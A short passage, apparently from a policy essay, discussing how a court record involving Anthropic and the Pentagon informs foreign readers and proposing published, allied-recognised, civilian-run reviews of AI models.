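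Courts offset this somewhat, because they work in public. The record in Lin's case shows foreign readers that Anthropic refused the Pentagon and won, but also that intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. A published process for reviewing models would help more than occasional lawsuits. Rasser proposes that allied governments recognise one another's reviews, which would give them some warning before a model became unavailable. China would be outside this arrangement, but it could still read the rules and compare them with what Washington did. The reviews would look less like a military programme if a civilian agency ran them instead of the head of intelligence.
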